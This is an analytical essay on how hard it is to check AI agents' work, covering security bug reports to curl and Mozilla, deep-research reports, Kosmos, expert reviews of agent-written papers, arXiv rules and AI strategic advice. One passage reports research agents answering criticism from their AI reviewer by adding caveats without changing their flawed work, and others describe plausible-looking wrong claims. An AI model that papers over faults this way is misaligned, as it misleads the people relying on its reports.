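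Over two weeks Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla classed 22 as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity, and Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs in total. So the 22 vulnerabilities made up about 20% of the reports, not far above the 15 to 16% at curl. Yet Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* describes the reports as quite unlike the false alarms that AI had brought to open-source projects. Each came with a minimal test case, a small input that reproduces the problem, so Mozilla's engineers could check the claim quickly. They began fixing the bugs within hours.

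When a report of a security flaw includes a test case, a computer can run the test on a clean copy of the program and dismiss the report within seconds if nothing unusual happens. An expert then reads only the reports whose tests cause the failure they describe. Without a test, the expert has to follow the argument in a false report to find the mistake.

Mozilla later built the same check into its own search for flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that early experiments with AI produced too many false positives to be practical on a large scale. The newer system has the model write and run a test for each suspected flaw and drops any it can't reproduce, so engineers no longer have to read the false claims that the model still makes.

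The two projects aren't a controlled comparison. Mozilla has paid engineers and was dealing with one sender that had a reputation to protect, while curl's seven-person team received reports from strangers. Anthropic also had an interest in making its model look good. But Mozilla had no obvious reason to single out the test cases for credit, and curl has since received a batch of reports from Anthropic that also came with tests.

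That batch arrived on November 5, when Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with material for reproducing it. The team needed several days to assess them. Stenberg reported that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs at all. The remaining one had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) described a real defect, but only 11% described a vulnerability. Tests quickly showed that curl misbehaved, but a person had to judge whether the misbehaviour could harm anyone, because that depends on how people actually use the program.

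### Making the sender supply the witness

These cases suggest that the sender of an AI agent's claim should supply evidence that makes it quick to check, and that the receiver may reject a claim without it. Stenberg recommends something close to this in *Do excellent vulnerability reports*. He says a report should contain a reproducer, ideally a self-contained program that triggers the flaw, because otherwise the team has to write one. He also wants a proposed fix, even an imperfect one, and a short opening paragraph written by a person. He thinks somebody who can't explain the problem in a few sentences doesn't understand it well enough to report it.

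Requiring a test with each report works because writing one is less work for the sender. An agent that has just found a flaw already has most of what it needs. Stenberg says that writing a reproducer used to be a really complicated part of a researcher's job and now takes a prompt or two. This makes the requirement fairer than it would have been a few years ago, since a beginner can meet it, but it also means the requirement no longer does much to limit the number of reports. An agent that can produce a test for any odd behaviour can send hundreds of valid tests, and someone still has to decide which of them matter.

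Some tests submitted as proof of a flaw only show the program doing what it is supposed to do. The Mythos analysis in May listed five vulnerabilities in curl as confirmed. After several hours of work, the curl team agreed with one, classed another as an ordinary bug, and found that the other three were limitations already described in curl's documentation. As well as providing a test, the person reporting a flaw therefore has to show that the behaviour breaks a rule in the specification, or at least in the documentation.

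A strict rule will reject some real flaws. curl runs on more than 110 operating systems, and Stenberg sees it as an advantage of AI tools that they can examine code for systems on which the team can't run its usual analysers. If the sender can't run that code either, they can describe the flaw but not demonstrate it. Flaws that depend on rare timing may also fail to appear when the receiver runs the test. Each false reject leaves a real flaw unfixed for someone else to find.

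Whether to accept that risk depends on how rare genuine reports are, how long each report takes to check, and how serious the flaw could be. Suppose that one in 100 reports without a test is genuine and that each takes the team 1.5 to 2 hours to check. Finding the genuine one would take 150 to 200 hours, which would be worthwhile for a catastrophic flaw but not for a trivial one. If the team required tests only for minor flaws, senders would call every flaw major. LWN reports that every report curl received was labelled critical. The team could instead exempt people whose earlier reports were accurate, though that would disadvantage newcomers who are right.

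curl's current policy divides reports by severity for another purpose. It offers no rewards, and it lets people report flaws below "high" severity publicly on GitHub, the site where the project develops its code. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help to assess them. This doesn't reduce the work per report but may spread it among more people, at the price of telling attackers about minor flaws a little earlier.

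The rule can't be applied to claims that a program has no flaws. An agent that searches a program and finds nothing has no input to send. It can send a list of what it examined, which helps reveal parts it skipped, but the list isn't evidence that the agent would have recognised a flaw in the parts it covered. The May analysis of curl came with such a list, which included the part of the program where Anthropic's scanner found the serious flaw four months later.

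## Research reports that must be checked claim by claim

An error in a research report, like a security flaw, can be easy to confirm but hard to rule out. "Deep research" agents search the web, read what they find and write a long report with citations. A reader can show that one sentence is wrong by opening the source it cites, but no single source can show that the whole report is right.

Suppose a school board asks an agent whether starting lessons an hour later improves exam results. The agent answers yes and cites, among many other sources, a study of 3,000 pupils. Before relying on the answer, the board has to check whether the study exists, whether it found what the agent claims, whether the conclusion follows, and whether the agent left out anything important. Each check usually takes more work than the one before.

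### From finding the source to finding what is missing

Checking that a source exists takes a quick search, and software can do much of it. ICLR (2026), a large machine-learning conference, received 19,525 submissions and found that many of them cited papers that didn't exist. It used software to compare references with bibliographic databases and web search results. The software also flagged real papers, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people looked at each submission with a flagged reference.

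Some people skip even this check. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey describes a court motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed with fabricated citations. The firm's own review missed them, but the opposing lawyers caught them.

To check that a source supports a claim, a reader must find the right passage and read enough around it. For example, a study of 3,000 pupils cited for a claim about exam results might have measured only how much they slept. A link from each claim to the exact passage saves most of the searching. *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) describes interviews with people who work on such evidence. Several found it hard to judge an AI summary without links to source passages, and one stopped using AI to find papers because it had invented too many.

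A link can't show that the agent chose a good source. The study may be out of date, or other researchers may dispute it. And when the agent drew a conclusion itself, the reader has no passage to look up. If the 3,000 pupils were sixteen, the study is weak evidence about ten-year-olds, and if their school also hired more teachers that year, the later start may not explain the better results. The reader has to know enough to think of such problems. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), the time it takes to evaluate an output depends on things like the reader's expertise and how new the contribution is, and can't be judged from the output's length.

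Suppose the agent missed three other studies that found no effect on exam results. The board then gets the wrong answer, even if every sentence in the report is accurate and every link works. Nothing in the report points to the missing studies, so to find them somebody has to search again, preferably with different terms, and read enough of the results to judge whether they matter.

Fully checking a research report repeats most of the work of producing it. Suppose a researcher would spend 5 hours searching, 25 hours reading 100 papers at 15 minutes each, and 10 hours writing a report that cites 40 of them. Checking the finished report for omissions means repeating the search and reading the 60 uncited papers, which takes 20 hours. Reading the 40 cited papers to see whether they support the claims takes another 10 hours. The checking ratio is therefore 30/40, or 0.75, because the checker skips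 only the writing.

There are ways to estimate roughly how many of the relevant studies the agent found that take less work. A specialist could list 20 relevant studies without looking at the report. If 15 of them appear in it, the agent probably found about three quarters of the relevant studies. This estimate tends to be too high, because well-known studies turn up however people search. The agent can also provide its search terms and a list of the papers it rejected. These records show where it looked, but they can't include papers that the search never returned.

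Experts can find a lot to add to an AI assistant's draft when they look. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes how 13 authors wrote a report on climate change with an AI assistant. The list of references grew from 26 in the assistant's draft to 79 during one phase of the work, and the authors kept 67 in the final version. They logged about 34 hours in that phase, though the log includes some idle time and misses work they did outside the tool. Some of the new references went with new text, since the report also doubled in length.

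### Seventeen hours for 200 claims

Checking a report with 200 claims at five minutes per claim would take 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, and that covers only whether the sources exist and support the claims.

Five minutes is plausible for simple facts. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three professional annotators check about 1,950 claims from short answers that language models gave to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The work took 294 hours, or about three minutes per judgement. At that speed one person would need 10 hours for 200 claims. But the annotators didn't have to search, because the team had already collected about nine web pages for each claim. Even so, they couldn't settle 29% of the claims, and 21% of the rest were wrong.

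Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) write in *DeepFact* that a single claim in a deep-research report can take hours to check, because it may rest on several technical papers. If 10 of the 200 claims need three hours each and the other 190 need five minutes, the total checking time rises from about 17 hours to about 46.

A reader who can't spare that time can check a random sample of 20 claims in 100 minutes. If 5% of the report's claims are wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the sample has a 64% chance of containing at least one error. (The exact figure for 10 wrong claims in 200 is 66%, because no claim is drawn twice.)

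Even if all 20 sampled claims are right, the report may still contain many errors. If a share p of its claims is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample is (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. So at 95% confidence, the reader can rule out only error rates above about 14%, or 28 wrong claims out of 200. One error in the sample raises that limit to about 22%. Lowering it to 5% takes a clean sample of 59 claims, or about five hours of checking. To be 95% confident that no more than two of the 200 claims are wrong, the reader has to check 126 and find no errors.

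No sample of any size reveals an omission, because the reader can draw only from the claims that the agent wrote.

Random sampling is the right way to estimate an error rate, but it leaves the reader checking mostly details. In the Japanese answers, only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, and those were wrong about as often as the rest. A school board would do better to check the 50 or so claims that its decision depends on, which would take about four hours.

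### How often experts miss a wrong claim

These figures assume that the reader recognises every wrong claim in the sample. Huang and colleagues tested this with specialists who had doctoral-level training. Each specialist proposed six research questions in a field where they had published, then chose the three resulting AI reports they felt most confident judging. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the ones to check. They had altered four in five of these hidden claims to introduce a realistic mistake, such as a misattributed citation or a finding stretched beyond the evidence. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

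They judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Since 80% of those claims were faulty, someone who rejected every one would have scored about 80%.

The score also limits the detection rate d to between 51% and 76%. If s is the share of sound claims that the specialists accepted, then 0.8d + 0.2s = 0.608, so d is 51% if they accepted every sound claim (s = 1) and 76% if they accepted none (s = 0).

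If the reader catches only 51% of the errors in the sample of 20, and 5% of the claims are wrong, the chance of noticing at least one error falls from 64% to about 40%. A sample that looks clean then rules out only error rates above about 27%.

Huang and colleagues then had the specialists recheck the claims using evidence gathered by AI agents. After four rounds, the specialists judged 90.9% of the hidden claims correctly. Some of the improvement may come from looking again, but it's also easier to judge evidence than to find it.

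### Which statements in Kosmos reports were wrong

Kosmos is an AI system from the company Edison Scientific that analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes three or four reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked independent scientists to judge them. The scientists didn't see the code or the papers that Kosmos had cited. They had to reproduce each result with their own analysis or find their own support in the literature. The percentages that Mitchener and colleagues published imply these counts:

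| Kind of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Synthesis statements, which interpret the data in light of the literature, were the least accurate. There were only 19 of them, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%, and the gap with other statements may be smaller than it looks.

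Part of the gap may come from errors in the material that Kosmos combined. If a synthesis rests on one data analysis and one literature statement, and their errors are independent, both are right about 70% of the time (0.855 × 0.821). Under the same assumption, five literature statements are all right 37% of the time. A synthesis can be true even if a statement behind it is false, but the reader has no good reason to believe it. To judge a synthesis properly, the reader also has to check the statements it depends on, so syntheses, which are the statements most likely to be wrong, also take the most work to check.

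Mitchener and colleagues leave out checking when they estimate how much work Kosmos saves. They assume a scientist needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for a data analysis. An average run covers 1,500 papers and 166 analyses, which would take a person about 707 hours, or four months. Scientists who collaborated with the company estimated about six months. At the same speeds, redoing the 55 analyses and reading one paper for each of the 28 literature statements would take 117 hours, about a sixth of the 707. Checking these statements may take less time, since several can come from one analysis, but the 117 hours don't include checking the syntheses or searching for omissions. Just looking through the 1,500 papers for something Kosmos had overlooked would take 375 hours.

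### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Original research has to be worth doing as well as accurate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They then asked researchers who had worked on those papers, and who knew the subject as well as anybody, to review the results as if for a conference.

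One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other was about models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data make the predictions less accurate, but not when the data change harmlessly. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 of model usage and access to computers for experiments.

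The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and produced complete papers. The researchers intervened to fix a bug in the agents' software, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for clearer writing. The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

Any careful reader could see some of the faults. The second agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed that paper, called this "proof by example". He also noticed that the main text and an appendix described the agent's own alarm in incompatible ways.

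Other objections depended on Nguyen's knowledge of the field. He recognised the alarm that the agent presented as a contribution. Under one description it was exactly a method that other researchers had published, and under the other it was part of a second published method. He could confirm from experience that the failed signals don't work. He also knew that a rival method's code was public, so he asked why the agent had written its own version to compare against.

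David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personality paper, objected that the agent had picked its five traits by hand when psychologists have established sets. He also thought the main measurement might be circular. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then scored the trait by counting words from a list for that trait, so a model could score well by picking up vocabulary alone. He needed specialist knowledge to recognize the paper's strengths as well. One minor result interested him because it went against what researchers in the area expected, and as far as he knew nobody had published it.

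Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews. But the alarm paper had 36 references, compared with 69 in the human paper, and the personality paper had 16, compared with 52. The shorter lists don't prove that anything important is missing, but without the human papers for comparison, a reader would have had little reason to wonder whether something was.

Kirgis and colleagues write that such a review takes days, and that the reviewers had already spent months on the same questions. They don't give hours, but if a review took three days and the original work three months (about 65 working days), the checking ratio would be under 0.05. That ratio makes checking look much easier than it is, because the reviewers had learned what to look for by doing the research. An outsider would first have to spend some of those months learning the same things.

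Rejecting a paper is also quicker than accepting one, because a single fatal flaw is enough to reject it. The study therefore doesn't measure how long it takes to establish that an agent's paper is good, and reviews could take longer as agents improve.

The agents also had AI reviewers. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the points that the human reviewers later made. But it listed these points alongside minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the program recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

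Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written them, may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. A second run on the alarm question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar faults. Stronger models have come out since, so the rejections are weak evidence about what agents can do now. Reviewers would still need to know the field to judge a newer model's work.

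### arXiv stops taking unreviewed surveys

Most papers never get a review from people who have spent months on the same question. Researchers in computer science, mathematics and physics usually post their papers first on arXiv, a public website where volunteer moderators screen submissions but don't peer-review them. In late 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them.

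404 Media reported that arXiv made the change because AI had made such papers easy to produce. arXiv described many of the submissions as "little more than annotated bibliographies". According to The Decoder, authors now have to send proof of acceptance, and arXiv will probably reject papers without it. arXiv had never officially promised to take these papers, so the change was mostly stricter enforcement.

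The rule makes sense because a volunteer can check a letter of acceptance quickly but can't judge in a few minutes whether a survey's conclusions follow or whether it covers the field. However, the rule passes that longer check to referees, who were already hard to find. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals in which the share of review invitations that led to a completed review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. To get three reviews, an editor had to send about eight invitations in 2015, up from five in 2003. Major publishers now report that submissions are growing by around 20% a year or more.

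Conferences also need safeguards. NeurIPS, where the researchers in the Kirgis study had submitted their own papers, requires anyone submitting a position paper to state how they used AI, and requires reviewers to promise not to write their reviews with it. Peer review was also unreliable before AI. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same set of papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. An acceptance letter therefore shows that somebody looked at the survey, but it is only weak evidence that the survey is sound.

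arXiv has tightened its rules further since. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) reports that in late 2025 and January 2026 it required more authors to get an endorsement, after a rise in unscientific submissions that it couldn't sustain. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who post AI text that they clearly haven't checked. The Next Web gives invented references and leftover chatbot instructions as examples. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that Dietterich announced it in a thread on X and not on a formal arXiv page.

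The ban punishes the faults that are easiest to prove. An author whose references all exist is safe from it, even if the survey misreads half of them or ignores the most important work. Even finding invented references among so many papers takes a lot of work. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale. CERN Courier (2026) reported that by July arXiv was rejecting a larger share of submissions, and that the number it held for closer review had grown even faster. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, said this put a major strain on staff and volunteers, and that tools for detecting AI text don't stay useful for long because the models change and authors adapt.

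### Readers who would not have done the work

Unlike a moderator, who has to think about everyone who might rely on a survey, a private reader needs only something better than what they would otherwise have had. The school board may have no researcher and a week to decide, and without the agent it would probably have read a few news articles. In that case, a professional who spends 40 hours on the question is the wrong comparison, because nobody was going to do that work.

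How much a reader gains from an unchecked report depends on how much harm its errors do. Suppose each accurate statement gives the reader one unit of benefit and each wrong one does k units of harm. With 81 accurate statements and 21 wrong ones, as in the Kosmos sample, the reader benefits overall as long as k is below 81/21, or about 3.9. For the synthesis statements alone, the limit is 11/8, or about 1.4. An unchecked report is therefore often good enough for background, where a mistake does little harm. It is a much worse basis for a decision, because the reader is then relying on the conclusions.

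The reader can also use the report as a guide to the sources. If the report leads board members to three good studies they would never have found, and somebody reads them, it has been useful even if the agent summarised them badly. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a review for which Claude chose the papers and wrote the text. The result seemed competent at first, but the paper concludes that reading the sources is still essential, because reading a review is not like having read the work itself. That difference matters much more to a scientist entering a field than to a board member who was never going to read 40 papers.

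Scientists who do check often save time overall as well. *The Verification Bottleneck* cites a survey of scientists who said AI saved them time. Of these, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking AI's output, so the other 54% kept at least three quarters of it. But the survey left out scientists who saved no time with AI, and people can misjudge how much time they save, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did.

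Frey objects that checking an AI's work takes the expertise that the AI was supposed to replace. The people with the most to gain from a research report, such as the school board, are often the least able to notice what is wrong with it. The board can still limit the harm by trying the later start in one school before changing the others.

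## Strategic advice whose results come late

A school board can try a later start in one school and compare exam results a year later, but a company deciding whether to enter a foreign market rarely gets such a clear comparison. If a German maker of garden furniture asks an AI agent whether to start selling in Poland and the agent recommends it, the directors can check the facts in its report. Whether the recommendation is good, though, depends on what happens over the next few years.

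If the company goes ahead, loses money in Poland for three years and then closes the business there, the directors still can't tell whether the advice was bad. Two rainy summers may have ruined a sound plan, or the company may have hired the wrong sales manager. Luck can't average out, because the company enters Poland only once. The directors also never see how it would have done if it had stayed at home or gone to Austria. Success would be just as hard to interpret, though they would probably be less inclined to question it.

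Even a clear result would come too late to help much in choosing an adviser. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A company that followed a three-year plan written by GPT-4 could have judged the results in 2026, after OpenAI had replaced the model several times.

### Goods whose quality the buyer never learns

Economists call purchases like this *credence goods*, meaning goods whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, adding to an older classification of goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) illustrates the older categories with clothes, which a buyer can judge by inspecting them, and wine, which a buyer can judge by drinking it. A car repair is a credence good because the car may run well afterwards and the owner still can't tell whether it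 needed the new part.

A user can check a formal proof before relying on it, and can find some of a program's faults by running it. Strategic advice is more like a car repair, which is hard for the customer to judge. But a mechanic usually knows whether the old part was worn out, and the owner can ask a second mechanic to look at it. An adviser who recommends Poland may be honest and still not know whether the recommendation is right. A second adviser can disagree, but has no worn part to examine.

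### How many decisions it takes to recognise a good adviser

A company could try to judge an adviser by its record. Suppose, generously, that it could later determine for certain whether each piece of advice was right. If the adviser is right 60% of the time and a coin toss is right 50% of the time, how many decisions would the company need to see to tell them apart?

A common standard is a test that a coin-tosser passes by luck only 5% of the time and that the better adviser passes 80% of the time. The usual formula for the number of decisions is

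n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]²,

which comes to about 153. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much luck moves each score, and the divisor is the difference that the company wants to detect. Over 153 decisions, a coin-tosser would be right about 77 times and the better adviser about 92 times, and the pass mark would be about 87.

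A company that makes four big decisions a year would need 38 years to reliably tell an adviser who is right 60% of the time from a coin-tosser. Until then, an adviser's record could easily mislead. Over ten decisions, the coin-tosser has a 38% chance of being right at least six times, and the better adviser has a 37% chance of being right at most five times.

Larger differences in accuracy show up sooner. It would take about 15 decisions to distinguish an adviser who is right 80% of the time from a coin flip, but more than 600 to distinguish one who is right 55% of the time.

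Real records are harder to interpret than this. The decisions have to be comparable, and entering the Polish market has little in common with replacing a finance director. A coin flip may also be the wrong baseline. If seven in ten companies that enter a foreign market fail there, an adviser who always says no is right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the company.

The advice can still be valuable. If each decision gains or loses €1 million, an adviser who is right 60% of the time earns the company an average of €200,000 per decision. But the company can't confirm that it is getting this benefit. It also can't apply the break-even rule for unreviewed work, because it has no estimate of how often the adviser is right.

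### Consultants and shopkeepers who used AI advice

Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait for results by inventing a decision whose right answer they already know. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom worked with GPT-4. The team chose one task, a business case, because it expected the model to fail. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, writes in his newsletter One Useful Thing that such a task was hard to find because the model was so capable. They settled on a problem that people could solve but that would get a wrong, convincing answer from GPT-4.

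Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84% got the case right, compared with about 70% of those who had GPT-4 and about 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and guidance on how to use it. The guidance may have made consultants trust the model more, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

The researchers knew which consultants were wrong because they had built the case around a known answer. A real client would have had a convincing report whether the advice was right or wrong. Newer models might well solve that case, so the experiment's percentages are a poor guide to how often AI advice is wrong today. But when a newer model does make a convincing mistake, the client still has no known answer to check it against.

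Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, had no answer key either, but they had a control group. They recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as fast-food stalls and poultry farms, and randomly gave half of them a business adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4. The other half got business guides, which only one owner in the study later mentioned when describing changes to the business. The researchers then surveyed all the owners about their revenue and profit over the next two months.

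On average, the adviser made no detectable difference, with a plausible range from a slight loss to a modest gain. But according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser lowered the performance of owners whose businesses had been doing poorly by nearly 10%, and may have raised that of stronger owners by more than 15%.

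Weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they followed different suggestions. The average owner got nearly two dozen. Weaker owners tended to cut prices and spend more on advertising. Stronger owners picked suggestions that fitted their own business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the weaker owners lacked the judgment to filter out bad advice.

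That explanation is less certain than the split itself. The researchers assigned the adviser at random, but the owners chose which suggestions to follow. In an early draft, Otis and colleagues instead attributed the split to the harder questions that weaker owners asked. Two months is also a short time to judge an advertising campaign.

No single owner could have discovered any of this, because someone whose profits fell by 10% after a price cut couldn't have known whether the advice, a bad month or a new competitor was responsible. David Holtz, a co-author, told Columbia Business School that some evidence suggests human coaches can help owners make better use of AI advice. A coach can't predict the results either, but may recognise that cutting prices is a bad idea for a shop that already sells at a loss.

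### What a company can check in advance

Some parts of a recommendation are as easy to check as anything in the earlier sections. The directors can look up the facts as they would the claims in a research report, check the arithmetic, and see whether the parts of the plan agree with each other.

Suppose the agent's plan for Poland includes fixed costs of €1.2 million a year and a profit of €80 on each set of furniture, so the company has to sell 15,000 sets a year to break even. If the same plan gives the size of the Polish market as 100,000 sets a year and a newcomer's first-year share as about 3%, the company would sell about 3,000 sets and lose about €960,000. Anyone can find that contradiction in a few minutes without knowing the Polish market. A plan that passes this check might still be wrong, since its estimate of market share could be a bad guess.

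The directors can also test whether the advice depends on the facts of their case. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, asked seven AI models to choose between strategies in seven pairs, such as selling something distinctive or selling at the lowest price, and repeated each question 50 times per model. On most pairs, nearly all the models strongly favoured the option that is fashionable in management writing. They preferred distinctive products to low prices, and the long term to the short term however urgent the situation was.

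Describing the company in more detail made little difference. In over 15,000 trials with ChatGPT, it shifted the share of fashionable answers by 11% on average, sometimes increasing it. Listing the two options in the opposite order reduced the share by 19%, although the order has nothing to do with which strategy is better.

Romasanta and colleagues didn't test whether the advice was right. Distinctive products may be the better choice for most companies, in which case a model that nearly always recommends them would often be right. But companies such as Walmart and Costco have succeeded with low prices, so a good adviser should sometimes recommend that strategy.

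A director can run a small version of the same test in a few minutes by asking the question again with the options swapped, and then with facts that ought to change the answer. If the agent recommends distinctive products even for a company that has the lowest costs in the industry and customers who care only about price, the facts it was given probably had little effect on its recommendation. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test for salary estimates, in which only the job title changes.

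### Forecasts that come due

Advice usually rests on predictions, and some of these can be checked early enough to be useful. Besides asking whether to enter Poland, the directors can ask how likely it is that at least 40 Polish shops will stock the furniture by June. If the agent says 70% and only ten shops have agreed by then, the company can reconsider before it spends the rest of the money.

The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Exaggerating makes the score worse on average. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.25 by saying 90%.

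AI systems have become very good at forecasting. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), which runs a forecasting platform, said that AI models were not yet better than its professional forecasters but might overtake them by mid-2027. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in Hindustan Times, reports that on September 5 an AI system won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that others came second and fifth. It also reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI systems had matched "superforecasters", the most accurate human forecasters.

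Parity here means that the institute couldn't detect a difference, which doesn't prove there is none. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, likens tournament wins to exhibition results because the contests aren't strict head-to-head tests. Still, companies are already buying these forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the startup Mantic supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its industry.

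Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested forecasts closer to business strategy. They asked AI models and people to compare pairs drawn from 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and to predict which project in each pair would raise more. They publicly registered the predictions before anybody knew the results. The best AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered 79% of the pairs correctly. The best of three investors with business-school training got 67% right, and the combined answers of 346 managers were right for 56%.

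The study's 435 pairs come from only 30 projects. On its main measure, how closely each predicted ranking matched the real one, even the difference between the best model and the best investor narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level.

The managers' answers also show why the share of correct calls can be a poor measure of an adviser. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and most of the money went to a few of them. The managers' five highest-ranked projects raised 85% of what the actual top five raised. The best investor's five raised only 50% of that amount, although that investor had ordered more pairs correctly.

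A Kickstarter campaign closes within weeks, and its result depends on what strangers choose to buy. Csaszar and colleagues note that the results of many strategic decisions also depend on how well the company carries them out. Some forecasts take much longer to check. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI system gives a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040, and nobody can score that forecast for 14 years.

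The directors most need a forecast comparing what will happen if they enter Poland with what will happen if they don't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such "if" questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts interviewed for the article thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best human forecasters.

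A correct answer to an "if" question can still mislead. Companies that enter Poland may be the ones that were already doing well, so a forecaster could correctly predict that they will earn more than companies that stay at home, even if entering Poland adds nothing to their earnings. To test how well AI systems can tell causation from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, then compare the outcomes. Skill in the game may not carry over to real markets.

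A good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another either. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and in September OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. One surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20, but a run of misses in the same direction is more worrying.

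Even with perfect forecasts, the directors would have to decide how much they were willing to lose and whether to grow abroad or protect jobs at home. Nobody can score those choices as right or wrong, because they depend on what the directors want.

### Are human advisers any easier to check?

Companies have long paid consultants for advice they couldn't verify. Fortune (2026) suggests that AI advice may be a new form of an old problem, and Romasanta and colleagues compare the models to a junior consultant who repeats whatever is popular. The Kickstarter results support this view. The three investors ordered between about 52% and 67% of the pairs correctly, and a company hiring one of them wouldn't have known in advance which would be the most accurate.

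It is even harder to show statistically which of two advisers is better. Suppose a consultant is right 55% of the time and an agent 60% of the time. A company would need about 1,200 scored decisions from each to detect that difference by the same standard as before. If it can't show that the consultant is better, it has a good reason to take the cheaper advice, or at least to ask both.

Consultants still differ from AI models in some ways. A consultant whose plan fails may lose the client, and the client can ask what went wrong. Different consultants also make different mistakes, whereas thousands of companies may ask the same model the same question. If every furniture maker follows its advice to sell distinctive products at a high price, they will all compete for the same customers.

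In one respect, though, an AI adviser is easier to check than a consultant, because it can answer the same question 50 times without remembering its earlier answers. Hindustan Times describes how forecasting startups wipe their system's memory, give it only the information available before some past event, and see what it predicts. A company could test an agent this way on 150 past market entries in days, provided that the model hadn't already learned the results in training. The test would measure how well the agent predicts which entries succeed, but not how the same companies would have done if they hadn't entered those markets.

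## Using one AI system to check another

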